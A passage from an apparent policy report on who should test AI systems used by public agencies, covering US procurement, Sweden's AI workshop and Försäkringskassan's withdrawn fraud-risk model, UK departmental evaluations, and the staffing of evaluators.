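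GSA should take seriously the coalition's proposal that it negotiate directly with the leading developers and publish a list of models whose makers have accepted the government's terms. A benefits office has no chance of changing a developer's standard contract, and a small contractor has hardly more, but GSA might succeed because it buys for agencies across the government. It could ask once for early access to new versions on behalf of every office that uses them.

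### Adoption at a dollar a time

An April 2025 OMB memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), sets the rules for buying AI across the US government. It tells agencies to encourage competition, avoid dependence on one vendor and bring together staff from several fields to plan a purchase. It also favours performance-based contracts, which specify the result the government wants and leave the method to the vendor. For example, an office could pay for a letter sorter based on how many urgent letters it catches.

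The memo also aims to speed up purchasing. The coalition quotes the memo's instruction that requirements should "make it easy for vendors to offer state-of-the-art AI capabilities". Procurement offices can make buying easy and still test the AI if they have testers ready. Otherwise they tend to favor ease over testing, because a quick purchase gives them something to announce.

GSA's discounts tend to have the same effect. In August 2025, under a programme called OneGov, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. GSA has since extended OneGov to smaller firms. In October 2026 it signed a deal with (US)AI, a Maryland company unrelated to GSA's own USAi platform. The company will give agencies discounts on licences and pilots until 30 September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with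 a small business*).

These deals save public money, and a cheap licence is a good opportunity to test a product on 400 letters before relying on it. But they also remove the point at which an agency would normally have to justify a purchase. A manager who wants to spend $2 million on a letter sorter must explain what it will do, but may not have to explain anything to switch on one that is nearly free. By the time the discount ends, staff may have built their work around it.

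A very low price also weakens an agency's leverage, because withholding a dollar puts no pressure on a vendor. If the GSA clause applied to a one-dollar order, the vendor would owe at most 25 cents toward the cost of removing the system. The vendor is competing for the larger contract that may follow, so the agency should run its serious tests before the price goes up.

### How officials actually buy AI

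Researchers have found that purchasing rules often have less effect in practice than on paper. For *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), Zick, Kortz and colleagues collected lessons from officials in Brazil, Singapore and Canada, where governments had already added risk categories, disclosure rules and assessments to their purchasing. They found problems with expertise, risk ratings and transparency, and warned that officials could end up following such procedures for show. Their work predates the current American rules, but the GSA clause also raises the problem of expertise, because a buyer who uses a checklist to ask about error rates still needs someone who can judge the answer.

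For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees of seven cities and found that the cities often acquired AI without a conventional public tender. Even a city with excellent questions for bidders may never get to ask them, because a department has bought a small subscription or accepted a free trial. Seven cities are too few to show how common this is across the country, and federal agencies buy under different rules. But federal agencies also acquire AI without a tender whenever a vendor adds a chatbot to software they already own.

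Britain has relied mostly on guidance. Its *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advised public bodies to buy with a team of mixed expertise, assess their data first, avoid systems that nobody can explain and plan for the product's whole life. A 2024 Cabinet Office note added sample questions that buyers can put to bidders about their use of AI, including in the service they propose to deliver. Honest answers will be useful, but the questions only gather information and do not test bidders' claims.

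In *Buying AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, looked at what this guidance offers local councils. It found no clear and complete account of how to buy AI in the public interest, so councils had to assemble one from several documents. A council officer who buys school meals as well as software is unlikely to do that well. A shared team of testers could help such an officer more than another document would.

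### When testers should sit with the buyers

A procurement office is a good place for evaluators when many public bodies buy the same product for the same job. Police face search is the clearest example. A national tender for software that transcribes hospital notes might also qualify, if the test included enough accents and specialities. The buyers can test every finalist on the same material and refuse to sign with any that fail. This gives them more power over a vendor than any other body that could host evaluators.

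The case for placing evaluators in procurement offices is much weaker for general-purpose tools. A central buyer signing an agreement for a chatbot can't test the letter sorter that some office will build with it eight months later, using an instruction about eviction dates. The central office has the most power before anyone knows what the product will be used for.

Contracting officers also move on to the next purchase after a sale, while the duty to retest lasts as long as the product does. The GSA clause gives agencies the right to retest but doesn't require them to. That duty comes from the OMB rules on high-impact AI, so it falls on the department.

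Independence is a smaller but real concern. GSA has long funded its schedules with a 0.75 per cent fee on vendors' sales through them. Even if staff never pass bad products for the sake of that fee, an organisation that measures its success by sales and savings gains neither when a product fails its test, and it will find it easier to hire another negotiator than another statistician.

A procurement office without testers on its staff can hold the right to test an AI tool but can't use it, though it can help others do so. A contracting officer could decline to sign for a high-impact tool until the order names the person who will run the first test, the cases that person will use and the date of the next test. The officer wouldn't need to understand the statistics, only to check that these details were filled in and call someone named in the order before authorising payment.

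## Operating agencies that test for others

Many small public bodies would have nobody to name in that order. A municipality with one lawyer and no statistician could borrow a tester from an agency that already runs AI on its own cases. A tax authority or a social insurance agency has servers suitable for confidential records and engineers who run large systems. Its staff also know how a late payment affects a family. Sweden has decided to build its shared AI capacity on two such agencies.

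### The Swedish AI workshop

On 8 January 2026 the Swedish government told Försäkringskassan and the Tax Agency, Skatteverket, to set up an "AI workshop" for the whole public sector. The order, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att etablera en AI-verkstad* (2026), gave them until 1 July to put a limited version into use and until 13 January 2027 to report back. Each agency got an extra 100 million kronor for 2026, and the government plans to give the same sum every year to 2030, for a total of a billion kronor, or very roughly $100 million. One year's funding for both agencies is about twice the budget of the American centre that tests advanced models, but it has to cover servers and support staff as well as testers.

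In July 2025 the government asked Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket to examine whether such a workshop could work, but it gave the order to build it four days before their answer was due. In that answer, *Svar på regeringsuppdraget att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad* (2026), the agencies call the workshop necessary but admit that time was short and that some important questions remain open.

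The study makes a good case that small bodies need help. Municipal staff told the agencies that every public body now interprets the same laws and assesses the same AI tools on its own, with different results. Some municipalities have a legal department for this, while others have one lawyer who handles every legal question. The staff wanted practical guidance they could rely on when making a decision, and mostly expected to use finished services rather than build their own.

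Försäkringskassan has direct experience of the risks when staff use whatever tool is at hand. In August 2026, according to Green (2026), in *Använde Google Translate på jobbet*, a disciplinary board referred a case to a prosecutor about some of the agency's employees, who had allegedly exposed sensitive personal data by using Google's translation service at work. Translation is one of the first examples the agencies give of a service the workshop could offer.

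### Three environments and a catalogue

The workshop's technical platform has three separate environments, each with its own rules:

| Environment | What a public body may do there | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Try out ideas, tools and models | Run live services, handle live data routinely or run load tests |
| Development | Build and test a service for its own use | Run live services |
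| Production | Run finished services, with monitoring and support | Experiment, develop or test |

The benefits office could use the lab to compare a few models on made-up letters, then connect its scanner and run the 400 real letters in the development environment. If the sorter passed, the office would normally run it with a private supplier, because the agencies reserve the production environment for services that need more security or control than the market offers. A service that handles letters full of medical details might qualify.

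A strict reading of the ban on testing in production would later stop the office from running its small weekly batch of known letters, which is useful because it goes through the live system. Testing a copy of the sorter in the development environment would not reveal that somebody had changed the live sorter's settings. The agencies do plan to monitor live models automatically for falling quality and bias, but a monitor can't detect that an eviction notice got the wrong score unless someone has supplied the right one. The workshop could solve this problem by allowing small, scheduled test runs in production.

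Finished services go into a catalogue. Some will come from the two agencies, which built them for their own work, and others from public bodies that hand over a tool for the workshop to maintain. The workshop will buy some from private companies and pass them on. The agencies propose that each entry describe what the service is for, which requirements the reviewers applied and how the service meets them. This would be more useful to a buyer than a quality mark. A benefits office, for example, could see that the reviewers had checked a letter sorter for data security but not for missed eviction notices.

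The workshop is also meant to help with purchases, possibly through shared framework agreements or a dynamic purchasing system, which any supplier that meets the entry requirements can join at any time. Skatteverket's *Målet för AI-verkstaden* compares the catalogue favourably with buying solutions "without independent validation" (in translation) and says that testing in controlled environments can catch errors before they affect citizens.

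Advice ranges from templates and checklists to an "AI task force" that can visit a municipality. The task force would have a small permanent staff and hire consultants when demand rises. The agencies want to charge for its help, but the municipalities with the least expertise may also have the least money. Fees create the same problem for central digital agencies.

### What the pilot measured

The two agencies tried the idea with one municipality, Mörbylånga on the island of Öland, which they chose because it was small and keen on new technology. Staff there used a tool that finds and masks personal details in text, including names, identity numbers, phone numbers, place names and bank accounts. Försäkringskassan had built and trained the tool and already used it every day. The municipality got its own copy and could paste in text, upload PDF files or connect the tool to other software. The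 tool deleted each text after returning the result.

The pilot tested the legal analysis, the contract, the technical connection and the user support, and Mörbylånga was very positive about it. These tests are useful because confidentiality law and contracts can stop a municipality from using another agency's software before anyone evaluates how well it works. But the agencies' account of the pilot gives no figure for how many names the tool missed.

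Such a figure matters even for a good masking tool. Suppose the benefits office wants to mask its 400 test letters before showing them to an outside evaluator, and each letter contains ten identifying details. A tool that finds 99 per cent of the 4,000 details will miss 40. If each of those is in a different letter, one letter in ten still identifies somebody. Mörbylånga's staff might never notice, since people are unlikely to check a text for names that a machine was supposed to remove. The agencies classed the tool as low-risk and reasoned that its remaining legal requirements, such as transparency, need not apply in full to a limited trial.

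The pilot's terms also limited what the host could see, because Försäkringskassan promised to handle the municipality's data only for technical processing or storage, and strict secrecy applied to the data. On similar terms, the workshop's engineers could run the machine that sorts the letters but probably couldn't read the letters to find out why it sorts the Somali ones badly. GSA accepted much the same limit on what it could see when it gave each agency a private copy of USAi. The benefits office could formally ask named evaluators to look at the letters if Swedish secrecy law allowed it, but the agencies describe the law on sharing data as one of their difficulties.

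### What had opened by late 2026

It is unclear how much of the workshop exists. Nearly three weeks after the July deadline, OECD's *AI verkstaden* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, still described the plans and the Mörbylånga pilot and did not mention an opening. As of early December, the two agencies do not appear to have published a quality review of any service. Their report in January should settle both points.

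Legal obstacles would explain a slow start. The government's order limits the workshop to what current law allows, and the study found that municipalities and regions must generally put paid services out to tender, even when the seller is a state agency. Competition law and the EU's rules on state aid may also restrict what the workshop can offer. The agencies concluded that a state-owned company would be legally simpler than splitting responsibility between two agencies, and they propose changes to the law.

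### Why not the central digital agency?

Sweden's central digital agency, Digg, publishes a model for judging whether an AI system deserves trust, as well as guidelines on generative AI produced with IMY, the data protection authority. The study order of July 2025, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad*, named Digg only as a body to consult, and the order of January 2026 didn't name it, though a reader who knows Britain's arrangements might expect Digg to run the workshop.

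The government's stated reason is that Försäkringskassan and the Tax Agency have already invested heavily in IT and AI infrastructure, which others should be able to use. Försäkringskassan also runs IT for other state agencies under a government regulation, and the workshop's shared cloud extends that work. Building the same thing at Digg would have cost more and taken longer. The government also planned to merge Digg into the telecoms regulator, PTS, by 1 January 2027. That would have made Digg an awkward place for a five-year programme, though the government did not cite this in its order.

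The choice of hosts puts the workshop close to real cases but leaves coordination to other bodies. In May 2026, in response to a separate government request, Digg proposed a national structure for cooperation on data and AI services (*Förslag på samverkansstruktur och tjänster för data och AI*, 2026). The research institute RISE sells public bodies a closed environment for testing open models on sensitive data, offline if necessary, according to Evertiq's *RISE erbjuder AI-sandlådor för test av känslig data* (2026). AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, planned to turn its shared digital assistant into a permanent service for the whole public sector (*The organizations participating in Svea demonstrate the bold leadership that Sweden needs*, 2025).

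Having several test environments may be healthy. The municipalities in the study warned that standard national services can turn into large, slow projects that are hard to use, and noted that new ideas come from many places at once. But three environments can also end up testing the same model three times, and a fault that RISE's customers find may still affect a workshop user months later. Publishing all the results in one place would be an easy remedy, though no single host has the authority to require it.

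### Försäkringskassan's risk score

The strongest objection to the Swedish plan concerns one of the hosts, Försäkringskassan. In 2013 the agency began using a machine-learning model to look for benefit fraud. The model gave each applicant a risk score, and a high score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency used the model for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child.

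In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a statistical analysis of the model. They found that it selected women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree too often. Among people who had done nothing wrong, those in these groups were more likely to be flagged. The model was also poor at finding men and wealthy people who had made fraudulent claims.

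The evidence is better than in most journalism about algorithms. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* names eight specialists who reviewed parts of the design, method or results. One works for Amnesty International, which campaigned against the system, but the others include well-known academic researchers on fairness in machine learning. The newsroom also published its code and data, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

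According to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024), the reporters could do their analysis only because ISF, the inspectorate that supervises social insurance, had earlier requested the data from Försäkringskassan. ISF had itself concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat people equally. Försäkringskassan rejected that finding as flawed and kept using the model.

### Six measures of fairness

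The team applied six standard measures of fairness, including demographic parity (whether the model selects each group in proportion to its size), predictive parity (whether its flags are correct equally often in each group), and the false positive rate (the share of innocent people it flags).

These measures can conflict, and a defender of the agency could use that to justify its model. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 parents, and 100 parents in the first and 50 in the second have claimed money wrongly. The model flags 120 people in the first group and is right about 60 of them, and it flags 60 in the second and is right about 30. A flag is therefore right half the time in both groups, and the model catches 60 per cent of the wrong claims in both. But it flags 60 of the 900 innocent parents in the first group, or 6.7 per cent, and only 30 of the 950 in the second, or 3.2 per cent.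 An innocent parent in the first group is about twice as likely to face investigators.

Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the eight reviewers, proved in 2017 that no imperfect score can avoid this kind of conflict if the groups differ in how often they claim wrongly. Some of the gap that the journalists found could therefore reflect real differences between groups. An agency can find out by investigating a random sample of claims, whatever their score. It would still have to decide whether catching more wrong claims justifies doubling an innocent woman's chance of being investigated. That choice is as much political as statistical, and the public couldn't debate it because the agency had never published the figures.

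Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly that the system fully complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to a benefit would get it whether or not the system flagged them. The second point leaves out the wait, during which some parents could not pay for basic essentials, according to the journalists' series. The agency also argued that revealing how the system worked could help people avoid detection. That is a good reason not to publish which details raise a score, but a weaker reason to withhold a table of how many innocent people in each group the model flagged, because the table would be of little use to a cheat.

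### How the case ended

After the investigation, a member of the Swedish parliament asked the government what it would do. In a written answer in February 2025, the minister assumed that the agency was applying the law correctly and pointed out that people who felt discriminated against could complain to the equality ombudsman (Riksdagen, 2025). A parent investigated because of a secret score would have had trouble knowing there was something to complain about.

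IMY opened a case in June 2025, citing the Lighthouse article as one of its reasons. In *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), it asked the agency what personal data it used, how the algorithm worked and whether anyone had assessed the privacy risks. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped, and it did not rule on whether that processing had been lawful (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)).

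The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. It has no plans to bring the model back, because it now receives absence data directly from employers and expects the data to be fairly accurate. This sounds like an improvement, because if an employer's records show that a parent was at work on the day of a claim, investigators have less need to guess from the parent's personal characteristics.

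The model's withdrawal was a good outcome, but it came seven years after ISF's criticism. ISF had access to the data, the skill to analyse it and independence from the agency, but it couldn't switch the model off. Only Försäkringskassan's own staff could do that at any time. IMY could order changes, and its questions may have hastened the withdrawal, but it did not open a case until June 2025.

The question may come up again with a new system. A government inquiry has proposed that Försäkringskassan make more use of data to prevent wrong payments. Sweden's human rights institute welcomed the proposal but warned that the results could be opaque and discriminatory (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*). In November 2026, IMY opened a review of the AI tool that the Public Employment Service uses to assess jobseekers for one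 of its programmes (Lund, 2026, *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*).

### Can such an agency review other people's AI?

Försäkringskassan's engineers could still test AI for others, despite the agency's record. Someone who can build a masking tool and keep it running can usually find the faults in a municipality's chatbot, and has no reason to hide them. An agency whose own model has been criticised in detail in the newspapers may also know better than most what to look for. In a May 2025 report on its AI work, Försäkringskassan listed discrimination and poor transparency among the technology's risks, about two months before it withdrew the risk score.

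The record matters more for the requirements behind the catalogue. If the people who write those requirements believed for years that a fraud model was acceptable because it complied with the law, they may not think to ask a supplier for false positive rates by group. There are wider signs of this weakness. In April 2026 the Swedish national audit office concluded that the state's work against ethnic discrimination in official decisions was ineffective (Riksrevisionen 2026). It found that the seven agencies it examined, including both of the workshop's hosts, mostly reacted to events and did too little to look for risks in advance. The audit covered decisions in general rather than AI, so it is only indirect evidence about how the hosts would test a sorter.

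The catalogue also creates the same conflict of interest that Britain has with i.AI, because it will include tools that its hosts built, such as the masking tool. Having the two hosts check each other's products would be better than nothing, but they share a budget and a reputation, so they have little reason to be harsh. ISF or a university would be a better choice to test these few services.

Försäkringskassan could show that it accepts review by publicly testing its old risk score. The model is out of use and the agency has no plans to revive it, so the argument that openness would help cheats is now much weaker. The agency could run the journalists' existing code on complete data, publish the rates for each group and explain which measure of fairness it would use next time. A municipality would learn more about the workshop's standards from that report than from a dozen approved entries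 in the catalogue.

Swedish law lets anyone see an agency's documents unless a secrecy rule protects them, so a finished test report would normally be public. It is less certain how that principle applies to material that passes through an AI system, and in September 2026 the government appointed an inquiry to work it out (*Regeringens Tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen analyseras med anledning av ökad användning av AI (2026)*).

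### Departments that test their own AI

British departments have found problems when testing their own AI, though they haven't always volunteered the results. In February 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to investigate for fraud. Its analysts found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic they examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Computer Weekly, the findings became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment under freedom of information law.

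By running the test, the department did at least part of what Försäkringskassan's critics wanted. But a statistically significant gap is only one that chance is unlikely to explain, and when a department handles a great many claims, even tiny gaps can be statistically significant. If a model picked out 2.0 per cent of one group and 2.2 per cent of another, with 50,000 people in each, the gap would be significant, although most people would consider it small. A gap of 2 per cent against 6 would also be significant, and much more serious. Claimants and MPs therefore need to know the size of each gap.

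The Department for Business and Trade had less difficulty publishing its evaluation, which came out in 2025. In late 2024 it had given about 1,000 staff a three-month licence for Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. In its survey, 72 per cent of users were satisfied, and 22 per cent had noticed made-up information in the tool's output. In a comparison on set tasks, people using Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than people without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

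At about the same time, the Government Digital Service ran a larger trial with 20,000 civil servants. It reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates. The business department's observed tasks show why such estimates need checking, since a person who gets slides seven minutes sooner will count the time saved but may not notice that the slides are worse. Neither trial settles how useful Copilot is, because its models have changed a great deal since 2024, and most of the business department's licences went to volunteers, who were probably keener than their colleagues.

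The business department had bought Copilot rather than built it, and a poor slide made with it doesn't cause anyone to lose a benefit. An evaluation with disappointing results did the department little harm and could save it the price of the licences. It is much harder to be open about a fraud model, because a department that publishes the error rates may have to apologise to the people it investigated, and perhaps compensate them, as the Dutch government did with its students.

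## Dividing the work between the centre and departments

A department that tests its own fraud model can see all the information it needs, but it has good reasons to publish little of what it finds. Evaluators outside the department are freer to report bad news, but they often can't see the cases or switch off the model.

The table rates the five possible hosts against the five conditions for technical scrutiny. "Strong" means the host usually meets the condition, "partial" that it does so for some tools or at some stages, and "weak" that it usually doesn't. The ratings are judgements about the hosts as governments have set them up so far.

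| Host | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to stop a use | Duty to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central digital agency | Weak: staff see the model but seldom the office's letters | Strong: it has enough work for full-time specialists | Partial: it has no stake in an office's launch, but wants offices to use its own platform and tools | Weak: it can withdraw a model or sometimes refuse money, but can't halt one office's use | Weak: it checks new models and leaves offices to retest what they build |
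| Chief AI officer | Strong: the department holds the cases and runs the system | Partial: a large department can employ a team, a small one perhaps one person | Weak: the officer's job includes promoting AI | Strong: the officer can suspend a use the same day | Partial: American rules require retests, but each agency sets the schedule |
| AI safety institute | Partial: it gets models before release, but no letters | Strong: it tests models all year | Partial: it sells nothing, but needs developers' cooperation and may answer to officials who promote AI | Weak: it can't stop a developer or a department | Weak: it moves on to the next model |
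| Procurement office | Partial: it can write access into a contract, but has no cases | Weak: it employs negotiators, rarely statisticians | Partial: it doesn't run the project, but counts success in sales and savings | Partial: it can refuse to sign, but seldom follows the product afterwards | Weak: the American clause gives a right to retest and no duty |
| Operating agency that tests for others | Partial: secrecy rules can keep it from a customer's cases | Partial: its engineers run large systems, but may overlook unfairness | Partial: it can be frank about other people's tools, less so about its own | Weak: it can drop a tool from its catalogue, but the customer decides | Partial: it can monitor only the tools it hosts |

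It makes little sense to add up the marks, because skill can't make up for a lack of access to the letters. But departments have the letters and can switch the system off, while the centre has the specialists and is somewhat independent of the launch, so there is an obvious reason to combine them. Retesting would still be a weakness, because no host has a strong mark for it, and two hosts that each tend to skip it will probably both do so.

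### Models for the centre, uses for departments

The usual proposal is that the centre tests models and departments test uses. American policy already leans this way. The national AI centre works with GSA on USAi, and NIST notes that the White House's AI Action Plan also calls for the centre to publish guidance so that agencies can evaluate AI systems themselves. This division works only if model tests can be shared, tests of uses are too specific to each department to share, and departments act on what the centre finds.

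Offices can share some model tests. If the centre finds that a model reads Somali badly, every benefits office that receives letters in Somali can usually rule it out before a caseworker marks anything. An office still has to check a model that passes the centre's test, because the office's scanner may capture only half of each letter, or a contractor may have written the model's instructions with English letters in mind.

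Two offices using the same model may also have different products, because USAi adds a content filter to some models and a contractor may not. A filter meant to block violent material could conceivably block a tenant's letter describing why she had to leave home. Offices can also share only what the centre publishes, which is a problem while the American centre's public reports remain suspended.

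Departments can share some of the work of testing a use. One laboratory tested the face-search software for every British police force. Under current American rules, agencies should also streamline approvals, where possible, for uses with closely related settings and similar risks. If twelve benefits offices buy the same letter sorter, they can share the test design, the pass mark and a set of made-up letters for the scanner. Each still needs to test a sample of its own post, because an office with many Somali claimants can't rely on another office's score.

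The proposal also leaves out the system built around the model. When GSA launched USAi, it promised to help agencies identify "strengths and limitations across different AI systems", and an official could reasonably take "systems" to include the letter sorter.

Each side can then assume that the other has tested the system. The project manager writes "model tested by GSA" in the impact assessment, and the head of the benefits office signs it. The centre later sees in the public inventory that the office completed its pre-launch test, and counts the sorter as a success. The scanner still drops everything after page two, even though nobody has lied.

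A one-page checklist would prevent most of this. The centre would list what it had not tested, such as the scanner, the instruction and letters in Somali, and before launch the department would write a name and date beside each item it had tested. A blank would mean nobody had tested that item, and the official who signed the sheet would be answerable for it.

Departments don't reliably act on central findings either, partly because they bear the consequences. When police chiefs raised the face-search threshold, forces lost three quarters of their leads while the laboratory was unaffected, which probably helps explain why the change lasted only a month. A department may also be right to reject a finding if the centre has misunderstood how staff use the tool. Requiring departments to publish a response within a fixed time, either accepting the finding or giving reasons for rejecting it, would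 help. Under such a rule, the police would have had to defend the lower threshold publicly in 2024.

### Staffing a department with 90 high-impact uses

How much the centre could save a department depends on how long tests take, and nobody has published good figures for that. The inputs below are therefore assumptions, except for the figure of 90 uses, which is the number Veterans Affairs had in service in April 2026.

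| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| High-impact uses in the department | 90 |
| First test of each use | 6 person-weeks |
| Retest of each use, every quarter | 1 person-week |
| Working weeks per evaluator per year | 44 |
| Uses that run on one of ten common models | 60 |
| Time that a central model test saves on each of those uses | 2 person-weeks |
| Central test of one model | 6 person-weeks |

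Evaluating each use takes ten person-weeks in its first year, six for the first test and four for the retests. Ninety uses take 900 person-weeks, or about 20 evaluators. The central tests save two weeks on each of 60 uses, which reduces the total to 780 person-weeks, so the department still needs about 18 evaluators.

For the government as a whole, the central tests would save far more staff time than they take. Testing the ten models takes 60 person-weeks and would save 20 departments of this size a total of 2,400. The saving would be smaller in the United States, where the whole inventory of 445 high-impact uses is equivalent to about five such departments, but at roughly 600 person-weeks it would still be ten times the time spent on testing.

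Other assumptions matter more to the department than whether the centre helps:

| Change to the example | Person-weeks in the first year | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| No central tests | 900 | 20 |
| Central tests of ten models | 780 | 18 |
| No central tests, first test takes 3 weeks | 630 | 14 |
| No central tests, each retest takes 2 weeks | 1,260 | 29 |
| No central tests, shared tools cut each retest to 3 days | 756 | 17 |

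A centre that built good tools for retesting could save the department slightly more time than one that tested all the department's models. A tool might store the marked letters, run them through a new version of a model and list every letter whose score had changed. The centre wouldn't need access to the letters, because the department would run the tool on its own machines.

The workload is also uneven. Once all 90 uses have had their first test, the retests alone take 360 weeks of work a year, or about eight evaluators. If the department replaces a third of its uses every year, it needs about 12. Temporary help from a central team would suit the first year better than hiring 20 people and finding work for them later. Model updates cause smaller peaks. If 24 uses run on one popular model, and the vendor offers the old and new versions side by side for only 15 days, 12 evaluators would have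 to stop all other work for about two weeks.

The estimate leaves out the people who mark the test cases. If every use needed an answer key like the letter sorter's, which took two caseworkers 33 hours each, the department would need nearly 6,000 hours of marking. That is the work of almost four full-time caseworkers, who would come from the offices with the longest queues.

### Software bought like pens

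Of the work in this estimate, a government is least likely to fund the retests. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, explained why to a US Senate committee in *Harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience* (Pahlka, 2024). She argued that the government buys software as it buys pens and paper clips. It doesn't think it needs to know how the software works, and it considers the job done once the software arrives.

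One of Pahlka's examples is Jez Humble, an engineer at 18F who tried to buy cloud computing. Cloud customers pay for what they use, so Humble couldn't state a quantity in advance, and the contracting officer couldn't order without one. After two hours the officer explained, "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags."

Pahlka considers this way of buying much worse for AI, because AI systems are "literally learning all the time". Most language models don't learn from customers' letters between versions, but their test results still go out of date, so the conclusion holds.

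Funding follows the same pattern. In what Pahlka calls the project model, staffing rises sharply while a contractor builds the software, which then goes through a short acceptance test and passes to "operations and maintenance", usually under a separate budget. In our example, a project budget could pay for the 540 weeks of first tests but would then run out, leaving no obvious funding for the 360 weeks of retests each year. Pahlka prefers a product model, in which a small permanent team keeps improving the software, and says Congress would have to allow continuous funding for it.

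Pahlka says that a permanent team costs less in the long run, but describes the graphs illustrating this claim as fictional. A permanent team can also spend years improving a tool that the office should scrap. Retests protect against this fairly well because they give the office a regular reason to ask whether the tool is worth having.

The cost of testing isn't large. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year with overheads, ten weeks of their time costs about $57,000 and four weeks about $23,000. The first year of testing would add about 3 per cent to the cost of a $2 million letter sorter.

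### One central team, or none

The best argument for doing everything in the centre is that small agencies would struggle to do the work themselves. Even the American health department, which is very large, labels only two of its uses high-impact. By the same assumptions, those need 20 person-weeks a year, less than half of one evaluator's time, and the department would struggle to hire a statistician half-time. Langevin warns that when each agency builds its own compliance system, the results will depend on what it can afford, and that the agencies with the greatest effect on poorer people may be among those with the least to spend. Langevin accepts that a hospital and a benefits office face different risks, but sees no reason for them to have different procedures.

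A central team would also use one definition of "high-impact" for every department, so a department couldn't avoid a test by changing a label. Evaluating the American inventory at ten weeks for each use would take about 100 people, five times as many as a light check of two weeks a year and slightly more than 18F had when GSA closed it. The evaluators would need access to confidential records in every agency, and an office whose sorter had begun to fail on letters in Somali might have to wait its turn.

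The case for full devolution is strongest in large departments. One with 90 high-impact uses needs 20 evaluators without the centre and 18 with it, and its managers could reasonably think it worth paying two or three more salaries to control their own tests. Local evaluators also know how many errors the department made before it used AI. According to Pahlka, one in six eligibility decisions in the American food aid programme was substantively wrong in early 2024, and 44 per cent were wrong if procedural errors count. A sorter or claims assistant that makes mistakes in 10 per cent of cases might be an improvement there, but a central tester who sees only the tool's error rate couldn't know that.

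Local staff are also better placed to spot harmless uses. Agencies have long used AI to read handwriting on envelopes, and Pahlka feared that they would burden such tools with excessive paperwork after the 2023 executive order on AI. To avoid this, agencies need people "who can tell the difference, and who have the authority to act accordingly".

Size explains much of the disagreement. Veterans Affairs could run its own tests with little loss. A municipality or an agency with two high-impact uses can't, so devolving testing to them would mean relying on the vendor. A government that devolves testing only to departments with enough work for a team still has to make sure someone outside the project checks the results, because those departments score poorly on independence.

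### Hiring and keeping evaluators

Both arrangements need people whom governments find hard to hire. Global Government Forum's *Hidden challenges and strategies for success* (2026), which draws on talks with more than 20 senior digital officials, reports that digital staff typically make up 4 to 8 per cent of a civil service, though countries count them differently. One official estimated that companies built around 85 per cent of their government's digital products. Several said hiring was too slow. A government may take months to make an offer and complete its checks, while a company may take a week.

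Britain wants one in ten civil servants to work in digital and technology roles by 2030. According to *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's written answer, the share was 5.2 per cent in October 2025, up from 4.9 per cent six months earlier. Including cyber and other digital roles, it was 5.7 per cent. If this broader share grew at the same pace, it would reach 10 per cent around the end of 2032. Six months is a poor basis for a forecast, but meeting the target would require a much faster rise.

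The government doesn't know how many of these people should work on AI. Mian (2026), the top official in Britain's technology ministry, wrote to the Committee of Public Accounts in July that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". The ministry promised a digital workforce strategy and pay reform during the 2026–27 financial year, along with courses to retrain civil servants as AI and data specialists.

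The civil service filled about 50 per cent of its advertised digital jobs in 2024, down from around 80 per cent in 2020, according to Government Transformation's *Finding the next generation of government digital talent*. Pay is part of the reason. A government cyber specialist typically earns 35 per cent less than a private-sector counterpart, according to an official review quoted by Think Digital Partners (2025). For technical architects, who design large computer systems, Civil Service World's *Uncompetitive tech salaries hindering recruitment, retention* reports estimates that the gap is £17,000 to £30,000 a year. Nobody seems to have measured the gap for AI evaluators, but governments would recruit them from a similar market.

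To close a 35 per cent gap, a government would have to raise the salary by 54 per cent. The rise would cause trouble with everyone else on the same grade, but it may still be cheaper than hiring a contractor. The OECD reports, using British figures, that a contractor can cost three to four times as much as a government employee. Ministers who refuse the rise and then hire a contractor to do the tests would save nothing, and the contractor would leave with the knowledge of how the office's letters work.

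Pahlka argues that pay matters less than it seems, because the very large offers in the news go to people who develop models, while governments mostly need people who can work with models others have built. This is even truer of evaluators. The person who tests the letter sorter has to draw a fair sample, write a short program and notice that 11 of the newly missorted letters are in Somali. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) reports that the British public sector already employs nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals. Four hundred evaluators, enough for 20 large departments, would be about one in 250 of those staff, so retraining could fill many of the posts.

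Hiring methods lose some of the candidates who do apply. Pahlka told the Senate that about 90 per cent of open federal job competitions relied on a personnel officer reading CVs and on applicants rating themselves. Managers often received lists with no qualified candidates, and about half of all hiring attempts failed. Hiring a proven technologist could take nine months or more.

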